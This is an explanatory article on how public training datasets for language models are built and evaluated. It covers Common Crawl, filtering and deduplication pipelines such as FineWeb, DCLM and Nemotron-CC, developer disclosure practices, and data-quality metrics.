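# Public Training Datasets for AI: Curation, Quality Standards and Use in Safety Research

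## What is a public training dataset, and why do its contents matter for safety?

A training dataset is the set of examples that a machine-learning model learns from. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the examples are mostly text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and forum threads. A dataset is public if anyone can download it. Many of the large public datasets are derived from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Companies that sell language models mostly keep their datasets private, so outsiders who want to study how training text affects a model have to use public ones.

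### Tokens and training stages

Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a model of the same name, reports a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens.

No team of people can read a corpus of trillions of tokens, so programs decide what stays in and people check samples. According to Microsoft AI's announcement *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), 256,000 tokens are enough for a 600-page document, or about 430 tokens a page. At that rate, a trillion tokens would fill about 2.3 billion pages. At a brisk assumed pace of one page a minute, a person reading without stopping would need about 4,500 years to finish them. Microsoft's model was trained on 30 trillion tokens in its first training stage alone, which would take around 134,000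 years to read.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. For a text of T tokens, training lowers the loss

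L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it after seeing everything before it. The loss is small when the model predicts the text well. Nothing in the formula separates a true sentence from a false one, or a recipe for bread from a recipe for explosives. The model gets better at predicting whatever the corpus holds, and it gets most practice on what the corpus holds most of.

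Olmo 3, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its team published the data for every stage of its development (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources, along with a new collection of academic PDFs converted to plain text.

Midtraining comes next and uses less data, chosen more selectively. The term has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually one that includes some specialised material such as code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes it as a bridge between the two. The Olmo team used 100 billion tokens for midtraining, under 2% of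 its pretraining total, while Microsoft AI used 3.55 trillion, about 12%. Olmo 3's midtraining data contained mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, and the team added instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for the next stage. The team then trained the model on a further 50 to 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to teach it to handle long documents.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The Olmo team trained its reasoning model first to imitate example answers, then on pairs in which one answer was better than the other, and finally on problems for which a program could reward good answers. These datasets are tiny next to a pretraining corpus. Training the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, which has 32 billion parameters, took roughly 56 days, of which about 47 went on pretraining, midtraining and long documents, and 9 on post-training. Ettinger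 and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per hour for each processor.

### Common Crawl, the usual starting point

A web crawler downloads a page, stores it, collects the links on it and moves on to the pages they point to. Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit, has run one since 2008 and gives the results away. Its crawler prioritises sites near the well-linked core of the web. It obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers may fetch.

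The organisation publishes a snapshot about once a month. The October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawler gathered the August snapshot in two weeks from 40.2 million hosts, and that about 0.7 billion of its 2.14 billion addresses were new to the archive. The crawler had visited the other two thirds before, so the same page can appear in many snapshots. Common Crawl's home page advertises 3 to 5 billion new pages a month, which no longer matches the 2026 snapshots.

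Each snapshot contains the raw response from every server, including the HTML code that tells a browser how to lay out the page. Common Crawl also supplies a plain-text version. In August 2026 the raw files came to 84.78 tebibytes compressed and the text to 5.84. Together, all the snapshots contain more than 300 billion pages and take up more than 10 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes).

Common Crawl's archive is still a fraction of the web. Its main crawl engineer told the Mozilla Foundation (2024) that the archive is "very, very small" compared with the number of addresses that exist. Microsoft AI reports that Microsoft's own crawler fetched about 1.2 trillion pages, four times the whole Common Crawl archive, which gives some support to the engineer's claim.

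Few organisations can crawl on either scale, which is the main reason almost every large public corpus starts from Common Crawl. The archive is free and enormous, and it covers a wide range of subjects and styles. Corpus builders take its snapshots and clean the data themselves, as Google did for C4 in 2019, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi for RefinedWeb in 2023, and Hugging Face for FineWeb in 2024. The Mozilla Foundation looked at 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 64% had trained on some filtered version of the archive. Common Crawl makes a much stronger claim, that its data supplies 70–90% of the training tokens of nearly all large language models. It gave that figure to a British consultation on copyright, where it had an interest in looking indispensable, and most developers disclose too little for anyone to check it.

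### Public, openly licensed, curated, vetted

People use these four words for training data almost interchangeably, and a good deal of confusion follows.

A training dataset is public if anyone can get a copy of it, whether or not they have permission to reuse its contents. The text in Common Crawl's archive, for example, still belongs to whoever wrote the pages. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that users generally cannot republish what they retrieve from the archive unless fair use, an American exception to copyright, allows it.

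Text is openly licensed when its rights holder permits anyone to use, study, modify and redistribute it for any purpose. *The Common Pile v0.1*, which introduced an 8-terabyte corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, uses this definition from the Open Knowledge Foundation. A company that buys the right to train on a publisher's books also has licensed data, but its commercial licence gives nobody else access to that data.

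A curated dataset has been selected and cleaned by someone. FineWeb is curated, while the raw Common Crawl archive is mostly uncurated. Curators usually aim to make a model more capable, so they may well keep a page on how to culture a pathogen because it is clear and accurate.

"Vetted" is the least precise of these words. It should mean that somebody has checked the contents against a stated requirement and recorded how, so that users can rely on the result. For safety, the requirement might be that the corpus contains no working instructions for weapons, or no text planted by an attacker. EleutherAI's team checked licences carefully, with legal advice and a lot of manual work, but a licence check establishes the right to use a text, such as an out-of-copyright chemistry manual, and not whether its contents are safe.

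The term "open" is also confusing when applied to models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the finished parameters, so anyone can run the model and train it further. Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama are open-weight models. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training data and code, and often copies of the model saved during training. Examples include Olmo 3, Apertus from Switzerland, and Marin, a project at Stanford.

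Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards unrelated to the right answer improved a model's test scores as much as correct rewards did. One possible explanation is that the model's midtraining data included the test problems. Researchers cannot check this for an open-weight model whose training data is not public.

### How much developers disclose

Most AI developers disclose little about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may be due to new criteria and the addition of some new companies, but six companies that had also taken part in 2024 all scored lower, Mistral by 37 points and Meta by 29. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Publishing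 model weights did not go along with being open about training data or much else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30. IBM scored 95, so much greater transparency is possible.

Until about 2022, even OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a fair amount about their pretraining mixtures. EleutherAI blames the decline in disclosure on the dozens of lawsuits over training data that followed. Researchers at some companies told EleutherAI that they could not release their work on data because of the litigation.

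Even when a company discloses information about its training data, its wording can mislead, as a 2026 case shows. On 2 June Microsoft announced two models, MAI-Thinking-1 and the smaller MAI-Code-1-Flash, and described the training data of the first as "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed". Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted the phrase that day and wondered whether someone had finally trained a useful coding model without an unlicensed copy of the web. After reading the technical report, he added a correction saying that Microsoft had not. The Decoder covered the story in *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* and assumed that Microsoft, like its competitors, was relying on fair use.

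According to Microsoft's own report, most of the web text came from the company's crawler and the rest came from Common Crawl. Microsoft AI cut Common Crawl from about 300 billion pages to about 100 billion by keeping only the latest copy of each address. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced that to 24.2 billion. A quality filter later dropped the lowest-scoring 70% of English pages. Of the general English pages that remained, 4.6 billion were from Microsoft's crawl and 2.8 billion were from Common Crawl. Microsoft therefore took well over a third of these pages from a free archive, even though it had a trillion-page crawl of its own.

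In the version of the announcement updated on 8 June, Microsoft AI no longer describes the data as "commercially licensed" but as "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade". The August version, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), keeps the new wording. "Clean" is fair if it means curated, because Microsoft removed piracy sites, adult content and many duplicates. "Traceable" can only mean traceable by Microsoft, because the company withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons in its technical report.

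Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), published in August to meet a legal requirement for the European market, gives a little more detail. It names GitHub, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, but keeps the commercial suppliers confidential and describes the most heavily crawled sites only by type. It also discloses that Microsoft used conversation logs from consumer users of its Copilot assistant in post-training, unless they had opted out. The summary lists Common Crawl as a public dataset, although the technical report states that Microsoft used no "open source training datasets" in pretraining. The two statements are consistent if a raw archive does not count as a training dataset, but someone who read only the technical report's introduction would have been misled.

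### Why safety researchers care

Training data matters for safety because it affects both what a model can do and how it behaves. A model trained on detailed virology may be able to help someone misuse it, and a model may pick up good or bad habits from the conduct its training text depicts. To measure how strong these effects are, and how far later training can undo them, researchers need data they can see and change. They can test the effect of a certain kind of document by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes it, then comparing the two. This is impossible with a secret corpus, even if the model's weights are public. It is also expensive at full size, so the Olmo team released a sample of 150 billion tokens alongside its full pretraining mix. Access to training data also helps outsiders check companies' promises. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that some leading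 developers were warning the public about their models' knowledge of weapons and malware, while none of them had disclosed anything about whether or how they filtered such material out of pretraining data.

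## How is a web crawl turned into a training corpus?

A raw web crawl is full of menus, cookie notices, spam, pornography and duplicate articles. Corpus builders clean it with a pipeline, a series of programs that each do one job. The pipeline usually extracts the text from each page, then drops unwanted sites and languages, filters out badly written pages, deletes duplicates, and finally removes benchmark questions and some personal details. Each step also removes some text that somebody would have wanted to keep.

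Earlier teams often described their steps too briefly for anyone to repeat them. The builders of RefinedWeb in 2023, for example, deleted lines written "mainly" in capitals and counters such as "3 likes". *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out that they didn't publish what share of capitals counted as "mainly" or how they recognised a counter. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, was more open than earlier teams when it released FineWeb in 2024, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. It released the code along with the data, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reported the experiments behind each step. To test a step, the team trained one small model on data processed with it and another on data processed without it, then compared their average scores on eight benchmarks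 (standard tests with known answers). It trained more than 70 models this way.

### Extracting the text

A page's HTML mixes the article with navigation bars, adverts and styling. An extractor is a program that picks out the text worth keeping. Common Crawl's ready-made text files contain a lot of leftover menus, so Penedo and colleagues ran a free extractor called trafilatura on the raw files instead. The model trained on trafilatura's output did clearly better. Hugging Face adds in its web report on FineWeb that extraction was one of the most expensive steps, and that the ready-made text could be a reasonable compromise for a team with a small budget.

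Most corpus builders choose one extractor and apply it to every page. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) examines the drawbacks of this practice. The team, from Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington, started with the raw pages behind DCLM-Baseline, a public corpus from 2024. They extracted the text with three tools and applied the same filters to each version. One tool, jusText, splits a page into blocks and classifies each block by its length, its links and its share of common words. Trafilatura is designed to keep more lists, tables and comments, while resiliparse applies simple, fast rules to the HTML tags.

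Of the pages that survived in at least one of the three versions, 61% survived in only one. The differences also cluster by site. On about a quarter of the domains with 50 or more surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for at least 60% of those pages. Models trained on the three versions scored about the same on general benchmarks, which is probably why builders had not worried much about the choice of extractor.

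Combining the pages from all three tools gave up to 71% more tokens than resiliparse alone, with no loss on the general benchmarks. A second round of deduplication reduced the gain to 58%. Part of the 71% gain came from loosening the quality filter for two of the tools. With the filter unchanged, the gain was about 46%. Loosening the filter on resiliparse's output alone gave almost as many tokens (650 billion against 662 billion) and somewhat lower scores, but the team did not have the resources for enough repeat runs at this size to rule out chance.

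A bad choice of text extractor does the most damage to tables and code. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on a mixture in which one fifth of the text came from pages with data tables, then tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on resiliparse's text got 11.9% right, against 3.7% for trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText. JusText mostly deletes tables, and trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of cells. JusText also often deletes blocks of code, while trafilatura strips out indentation, which carries meaning in languages such as Python. In one experiment, the team continued training an existing model with added web pages about programming. The jusText version of these pages lowered the model's average score on a set of coding tests from 22.5% to 21.4%, while the resiliparse version of the same kind of pages raised it to 25.0%.

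Pipelines that read only HTML miss PDFs. These make up about 0.6% of Common Crawl's files, but many are long reports and manuals. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes how a team extracted more than 3 trillion tokens from them, in over 1,000 languages. Common Crawl used to cut files off at one megabyte, which affected about 2% of HTML files and 25.6% of PDFs in one 2023 snapshot. The team therefore tried to download 303 million truncated files again and recovered 162 million. Many of the other links were dead.

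### Blocking sites and identifying languages

Corpus builders usually filter out pornography by web address, before examining the text. For OSCAR, a multilingual corpus, Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues started from a blocklist that schools use to control internet access (*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, 2022). Its adult section had about 3.7 million entries. Some are for sites where users post their own material, including several social networks, so blocking them also removes all their harmless posts.

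A language identifier is a small program that estimates how likely a page is to be in a given language. FineWeb's builders kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English, while the builders of C4, Google's 2019 corpus, required 0.99, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). A stricter threshold keeps out more foreign text but is also likely to reject more pages that mix English with another language. Most identifiers cannot distinguish Traditional Chinese from Simplified, according to *FineWeb-zhtw* (2024), so its team had to write an additional filter based on characters and phrases.

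### Filtering by rule

The next programs measure simple properties of the text and discard pages outside set limits. Such rules take little compute and are easy to understand. DeepMind published an influential set of them in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on its language model Gopher. FineWeb's builders reused the set with its original limits, and the same limits appear in *FLUX* (2026), which describes a much newer pipeline.

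| Source of the rule | Property | What the program removes |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Length | Pages under 50 or over 100,000 words |
| Gopher | Average word length | Pages under 3 or over 10 characters |
| Gopher | Hash signs or ellipses per word | Pages above 0.1 |
| Gopher | Lines that start with a bullet point | Pages above 90% |
| Gopher | Lines that end with an ellipsis | Pages above 30% |
| Gopher | Words that contain a letter | Pages below 80% |
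| Gopher | "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have", "with" | Pages with fewer than two of these words |
| C4 | End of each line | Lines without closing punctuation |
| C4 | Number of sentences | Pages with fewer than five |
| C4 | Curly brackets | Pages that contain one |
| FineWeb | Lines that end with punctuation | Pages at or below 12% |
| FineWeb | Lines shorter than 30 characters | Pages at or above 67% |

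The rule about common words catches pages of keywords or gibberish, since almost any real English paragraph contains "the" and "of". It needs a separate word list for each language. *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on the multilingual successor to FineWeb, describes building these lists from the most frequent words in reference texts such as Wikipedia. For some languages, the reference texts contained so much English that English words ended up on the lists.

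A filter that improves a model can still remove too much text. When Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules one at a time, the punctuation rule gave the largest improvement on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short passage. But they left it out because it deleted about 30% of all tokens. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites full of machine-generated text, similarly reports that the rule rejected many valid texts when used as a filter.

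Penedo and colleagues looked for gentler rules by comparing a better and a worse sample of web text on more than 50 statistics. When a statistic differed clearly between the samples, they set a limit on it and tested that limit. Three of the 16 candidate rules went into FineWeb. Two are in the table, and the third removes pages with too much text in repeated lines. The paper gives this limit as 10% in one place and 1% in another. The lower figure fits better with Hugging Face's web report, where the share is only about 1% even in the worse sample. Together the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

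Rules like these work poorly on text with an unusual shape. Gopher's limits exclude a 40-word dictionary entry, and may exclude a page of statistics for having too few words that contain letters. Poems and lists of ingredients have short lines that often end without a full stop. C4's ban on curly brackets was meant to remove stray code from ordinary pages, but it also removes programming tutorials, because languages such as Java and C use these brackets everywhere. FineWeb's builders kept the ban, and they warn in their documentation that the corpus probably contains little code and advise users to add some from elsewhere.

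### Banned words

C4's builders also deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list came from a search engine, which had used it to keep rude words out of its autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this filter and examined the pages the filter had removed.

The filter deleted about 30 million of 395 million pages. That is 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, because the deleted pages were about three times as long as the rest. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages sorted into 50 groups by topic, only 16 groups, with 31% of the sample, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

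The filter also removed text associated with some groups of people much more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used a model that estimates a text's variety of English, and found that the filter had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Other researchers had built the model from tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, but the gap is very large. The filter was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a small hand-checked sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive.

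Dodge and colleagues advised builders to stop filtering with word lists, but some continued. The rules in *MAP-Neo* (2024), the report on a fully open English and Chinese model, exclude text containing listed words about pornography, violence and politics. FineWeb's builders filtered adult material only by web address, and their documentation says a significant number of toxic pages remain.

### Finding copies and near-copies

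Web crawls contain many copies of the same text because mirrors, news aggregators and templates repeat it and crawlers revisit pages. Earlier research, including *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), linked removing these copies to better models, and other work linked it to less memorisation of the training text.

Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can compute a short code from each text and look for matching codes. A press release that two newspapers have edited slightly differently gives two different codes, so builders need a measure of how similar texts are. FineWeb's builders broke each page into all its runs of five consecutive words. If A and B are the sets of runs from two pages, their Jaccard similarity is the number of runs in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

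J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Identical sets have a similarity of 1, and sets with nothing in common have a similarity of 0. Even light editing lowers the value quickly. Changing one word alters up to five runs, so changing 40 scattered words in a 1,000-word article alters about 200 of its roughly 1,000 runs. The old and new versions then share about 800 of 1,200 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.67.

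Nobody can compute this for every pair of pages, because a billion pages make about 500 million billion pairs. A technique called MinHash avoids the problem. A hash function gives every run of words a random-looking number, and the program records only the smallest number on each page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number is exactly their Jaccard similarity. If the runs from both pages are put into one pool, each run is equally likely to have the smallest number. The pages have the same smallest number only if the run with that number occurs in both, and the fraction of runs in the pool that occur in both is the Jaccard similarity.

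One number says little, so FineWeb's builders repeated this with 112 hash functions and divided the results into 14 bands of 8 numbers. The program treats two pages as copies if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band, and it can find such pages by sorting, without comparing pairs. Suppose two pages have similarity s, and there are b bands of r numbers. All the numbers in a given band agree with probability sʳ. The chance that no band agrees completely is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so the chance of a match is

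1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

For s = 0.75, r = 8 and b = 14, a given band agrees with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The chance that none of the 14 bands agrees is about 0.90¹⁴, or 0.23, which leaves a 77% chance of a match. The table gives the results for the settings used in FineWeb, RefinedWeb, and an example from NVIDIA's documentation for its deduplication software. NVIDIA's example compares runs of 24 characters instead of runs of five words, so the same two pages would have a different similarity.

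| Similarity | FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20) | NVIDIA's example (20 bands of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% | 38% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99% | 68% |
| 0.85 | 99% | over 99% | 92% |

RefinedWeb's 9,000 hash functions give a sharper cutoff for duplicates, at a similarity of about 0.75, than FineWeb's 112. Penedo and colleagues accepted the less precise cutoff for FineWeb because it saved so much computing and storage. As a result, they treated more than half of all pairs with a similarity of 0.7 as duplicates, though some may have been different texts built on the same template. They also grouped indirect matches, so if A and B both match C, all three count as copies even if A and B do not match each other. The program keeps one text from each group at random, so it can delete a corrected article and keep the version with the mistake.

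More deduplication can also make a corpus worse. The FineWeb team first removed copies across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest and working backwards. This cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, but models trained on the result hardly improved. The oldest snapshots had lost up to 90% of their text. The team then trained one model on the text kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text deleted from it. The model trained on the deleted text was better, and the kept text contained more adverts, lists of keywords and bad formatting. Good pages probably stay online and appear in later crawls, so deduplication had kept their newer copies and left the 2013 snapshot with pages that were missing from later crawls.

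The FineWeb team then removed copies only within each snapshot. This gave much better results and left 20 trillion tokens, which later filters reduced to FineWeb's 15 trillion. A page that stayed online for years can still appear dozens of times. The test models were trained on only 350 billion tokens, too few to include most of those repeats, so the experiment may understate the harm in a longer run. Developers still differ in how they handle duplicates. Microsoft AI kept only the latest copy of the page at each address for its 2026 model, although a similar step had lowered scores in the FineWeb experiments.

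### Benchmark questions and personal details

A benchmark is unreliable if the model saw its answers during training. Benchmarks get into crawls because their text came from the web or because somebody uploaded the finished test. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact matches and found between 2% and 25% of the reference answers from several tests of summarising and text generation, and 54% of the sentences from one test based on Wikipedia.

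Developers usually decontaminate a corpus by looking for long runs of words, often 13, that a document shares with a test question. This method misses paraphrases and translations, and it wrongly flags the source when a question quotes an encyclopaedia or a famous speech. OpenAI discovered a bug in its filter for GPT-3, its 2020 model, only after training, when starting again would have cost too much. FineWeb's published list of steps doesn't include decontamination, so its users have to do their own.

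Removing personal data is the least thorough step in the FineWeb pipeline. A program searches for email addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet) by their patterns and anonymises them. Names, home addresses and medical histories stay in the text because they don't follow such regular patterns. Some software version numbers look like IP addresses, so the program may alter them by mistake.

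### Marin's Datakit

Marin, the fully open model project that began at Stanford and is now part of Open Athena, recently published an example of the whole process. Its pipeline, Datakit, starts with 152 datasets that other people have already cleaned, containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). Most of the tokens come from the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and a European language-technology project, and much of those organizations' material comes from Common Crawl. Many smaller sources supply material such as scientific papers, mathematics problems and books.

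Datakit first records each dataset's source, licence and, where possible, version. It then converts everything to one format. Because several of the big suppliers started from the same crawl, it must then look for copies across the entire collection.

| Stage | Tokens removed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 25.25 trillion |
| Deduplication | 2.13 trillion | 23.12 trillion |
| Matching 13-word runs against benchmarks | 13.66 billion | 23.11 trillion |

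Deduplication removed 2.33 billion documents and left 16.38 billion. The removed documents made up 12% of the total but only 8% of the tokens, so they were shorter than average. Decontamination removed a further 0.06% of the tokens. Datakit deletes the whole document when it finds a match, so a long article can be deleted because of one quotation.

An 8% reduction is small for a collection drawn so heavily from the same sources. FineWeb lost 44% when its builders removed copies within snapshots. Datakit's suppliers had presumably deleted most of their own copies before publishing. The reduction may also be small because suppliers using different extractors end up with different pages, as the findings of Li and colleagues suggest. Two extractors can also turn the same page into texts that differ enough for deduplication to keep both.

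Starting from finished datasets saves a lot of work, but Marin inherits its suppliers' mistakes. Datakit can't recover a medical page that every supplier's filters rejected or a table that an extractor ruined. Searching for copies across all sources could also repeat FineWeb's problem with old snapshots. Hugging Face thought better filtering might reduce that effect, and Marin sorts the remaining text by quality and topic before deciding how often to sample each kind. The project's largest model yet, with 535 billion parameters, began training in August 2026 on a planned 18 trillion tokens (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*).

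## How do curators measure whether data is good?

Curators of pretraining data mostly judge text by the scores of models trained on it, as FineWeb's builders did when they compared pairs of small models. DCLM, a 2024 project, gave researchers 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and 53 tests for comparing ways to filter it. DCLM also found that human judgements of quality were of limited value in choosing training text.

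### Matched training runs

To compare datasets fairly, curators train a model on each, keeping the model size, design, number of training tokens and tests the same. NVIDIA did this with 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives their average scores on ten benchmarks: 60.1 for the high-quality part of NVIDIA's own dataset, Nemotron-CC, 57.0 for DCLM's corpus, and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb.

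Small differences between such scores can be due to chance. If a model gets about half of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point gain on that test alone is weak evidence of better data. Curators reduce the noise by averaging over several tests and by repeating runs with different random settings. They also avoid tests that are too hard for small models. On an exam with four options per question, a small model may stay near 25%, the score expected from guessing, whatever data it was trained on.

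Comparisons of this kind can also show how much data matters relative to model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public corpus and one published training recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per model, six years of better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, while six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Builders of recent corpora used similar benchmarks to choose their filters, so part of the twelvefold gain may come from a closer fit to the tests.

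### Bits per byte

The other common measure is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss per token is awkward for this, because two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Bits per byte avoids the problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model (a plain English letter takes up one byte). If a text has T tokens and B bytes, and L is the average loss per token in natural logarithms, then

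bits per byte = (T × L) / (B × ln 2).

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural-logarithm units to bits. Some experimental models predict single bytes instead of tokens, so the token count T equals the byte count B and only the division by ln 2 is needed, as in *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026).

Suppose a passage is 1,000 bytes long. One model splits it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 nats, for a total of 500 nats. That equals 721 bits, or 0.72 bits per byte. Another model has a larger vocabulary and splits the passage into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4 nats. Its loss per token is higher, but its total is 480 nats, or 0.69 bits per byte, so it predicts the passage better. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so a compression program built on the second model could shrink the passage to about 9% of its original size.

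A lower score in bits per byte is better, but typical scores vary a lot between kinds of text. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from the coding-model company Magic, reports that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.202 on private code, 0.404 on research papers and 0.678 on mathematical reasoning. A score is therefore only meaningful when compared with another score on the same text.

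Bits per byte can show improvements that a multiple-choice score misses. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 20%, it may still choose a wrong one, leaving its score unchanged, but the loss on the right answer falls by exactly one bit. However, the result depends on the text chosen for the test. A corpus full of encyclopaedic prose will look better on held-out encyclopaedia articles than on chat logs. Because Patel and Han were comparing very different corpora, they used benchmarks instead.

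### Classifiers and their examples of good text

Curators can't run a training experiment for every page of a crawl, so they train a quality classifier to predict which pages will be useful. They then use matched training runs to check whether the pages it selects produce a better model. The classifier's selections depend on the examples it was trained on.

DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a simple and very fast program. It learns a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages them over the page, and turns the average into a probability that the page belongs with the good examples. The bad examples were random web pages. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a machine-written collection of instructions and answers, and from highly rated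 posts in a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier therefore favours text that looks like a helpful answer to a question. Previously, the good examples usually came from Wikipedia or books.

This choice raised the average score on DCLM's core tests by 3.5 points over conventional choices. The team kept the top-scoring 10% of pages, which left about 3.8 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters trained mostly on this corpus scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

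For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face's team defined good text as text useful in a school. The team had Llama 3 70B, a language model, rate more than 400,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The instructions stressed primary and secondary school material so that the ratings would not simply favour highly technical pages. The team then trained a much smaller classifier to predict the ratings, ran it over all of FineWeb, and kept pages scoring at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. In matched training runs, the filter raised scores on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

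Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA thought that the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters both discarded too much. In *Nemotron-CC*, they scored each page with three classifiers, DCLM's and two modelled on FineWeb-Edu's, and used the highest score. A page that resembled a good forum answer could therefore stay in even if it had little educational value. They also stopped applying rule-based filters to high-scoring pages, because those filters had been removing good text.

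The team got the rest of the gain by having language models rewrite pages. The models turned low-scoring pages into cleaner prose and high-scoring ones into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. The finished dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them machine-written, according to NVIDIA. Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, and those trained on the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than those trained on DCLM's corpus. The full dataset only matched DCLM's, but it had four times as many unique tokens of human-written text.

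Rewriting may help because repeating facts in the same words is a poor way to teach them. *Physics of Language Models* describes earlier experiments in which a model often could not answer questions about a piece of knowledge, even after training on it 100 times in identical wording. The model could use the same knowledge when it appeared in varied forms. However, the rewriting model may add its own mistakes, and a small rise in false statements may not affect a benchmark average.

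### Atlantic-CC

Atlantic-CC, released in December 2026, replaces most of the older pipeline. Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, starts with a plain-language specification of useful training data. A language model reads the specification and a page's raw HTML, then either turns the page into clean training text or rejects it. One model does the work of both the text extractor and the filters, and a curator who wants different data can edit the specification instead of collecting new examples and training a new classifier.

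From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, the method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Liang then trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and tested them on two evaluation suites. The models trained on the new data had lower bits per byte than those trained on either DCLM's or Nemotron-CC's data, by up to 12.9%.

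In Magic's runs on research papers, raising training compute tenfold from 10²¹ operations lowered bits per byte by about 12%, and the next tenfold increase did the same. The models and test texts were different, so this is only a loose comparison with Liang's result, but an improvement of nearly 13% without extra training compute would be very large. It is also the best result Liang reports, not the average.

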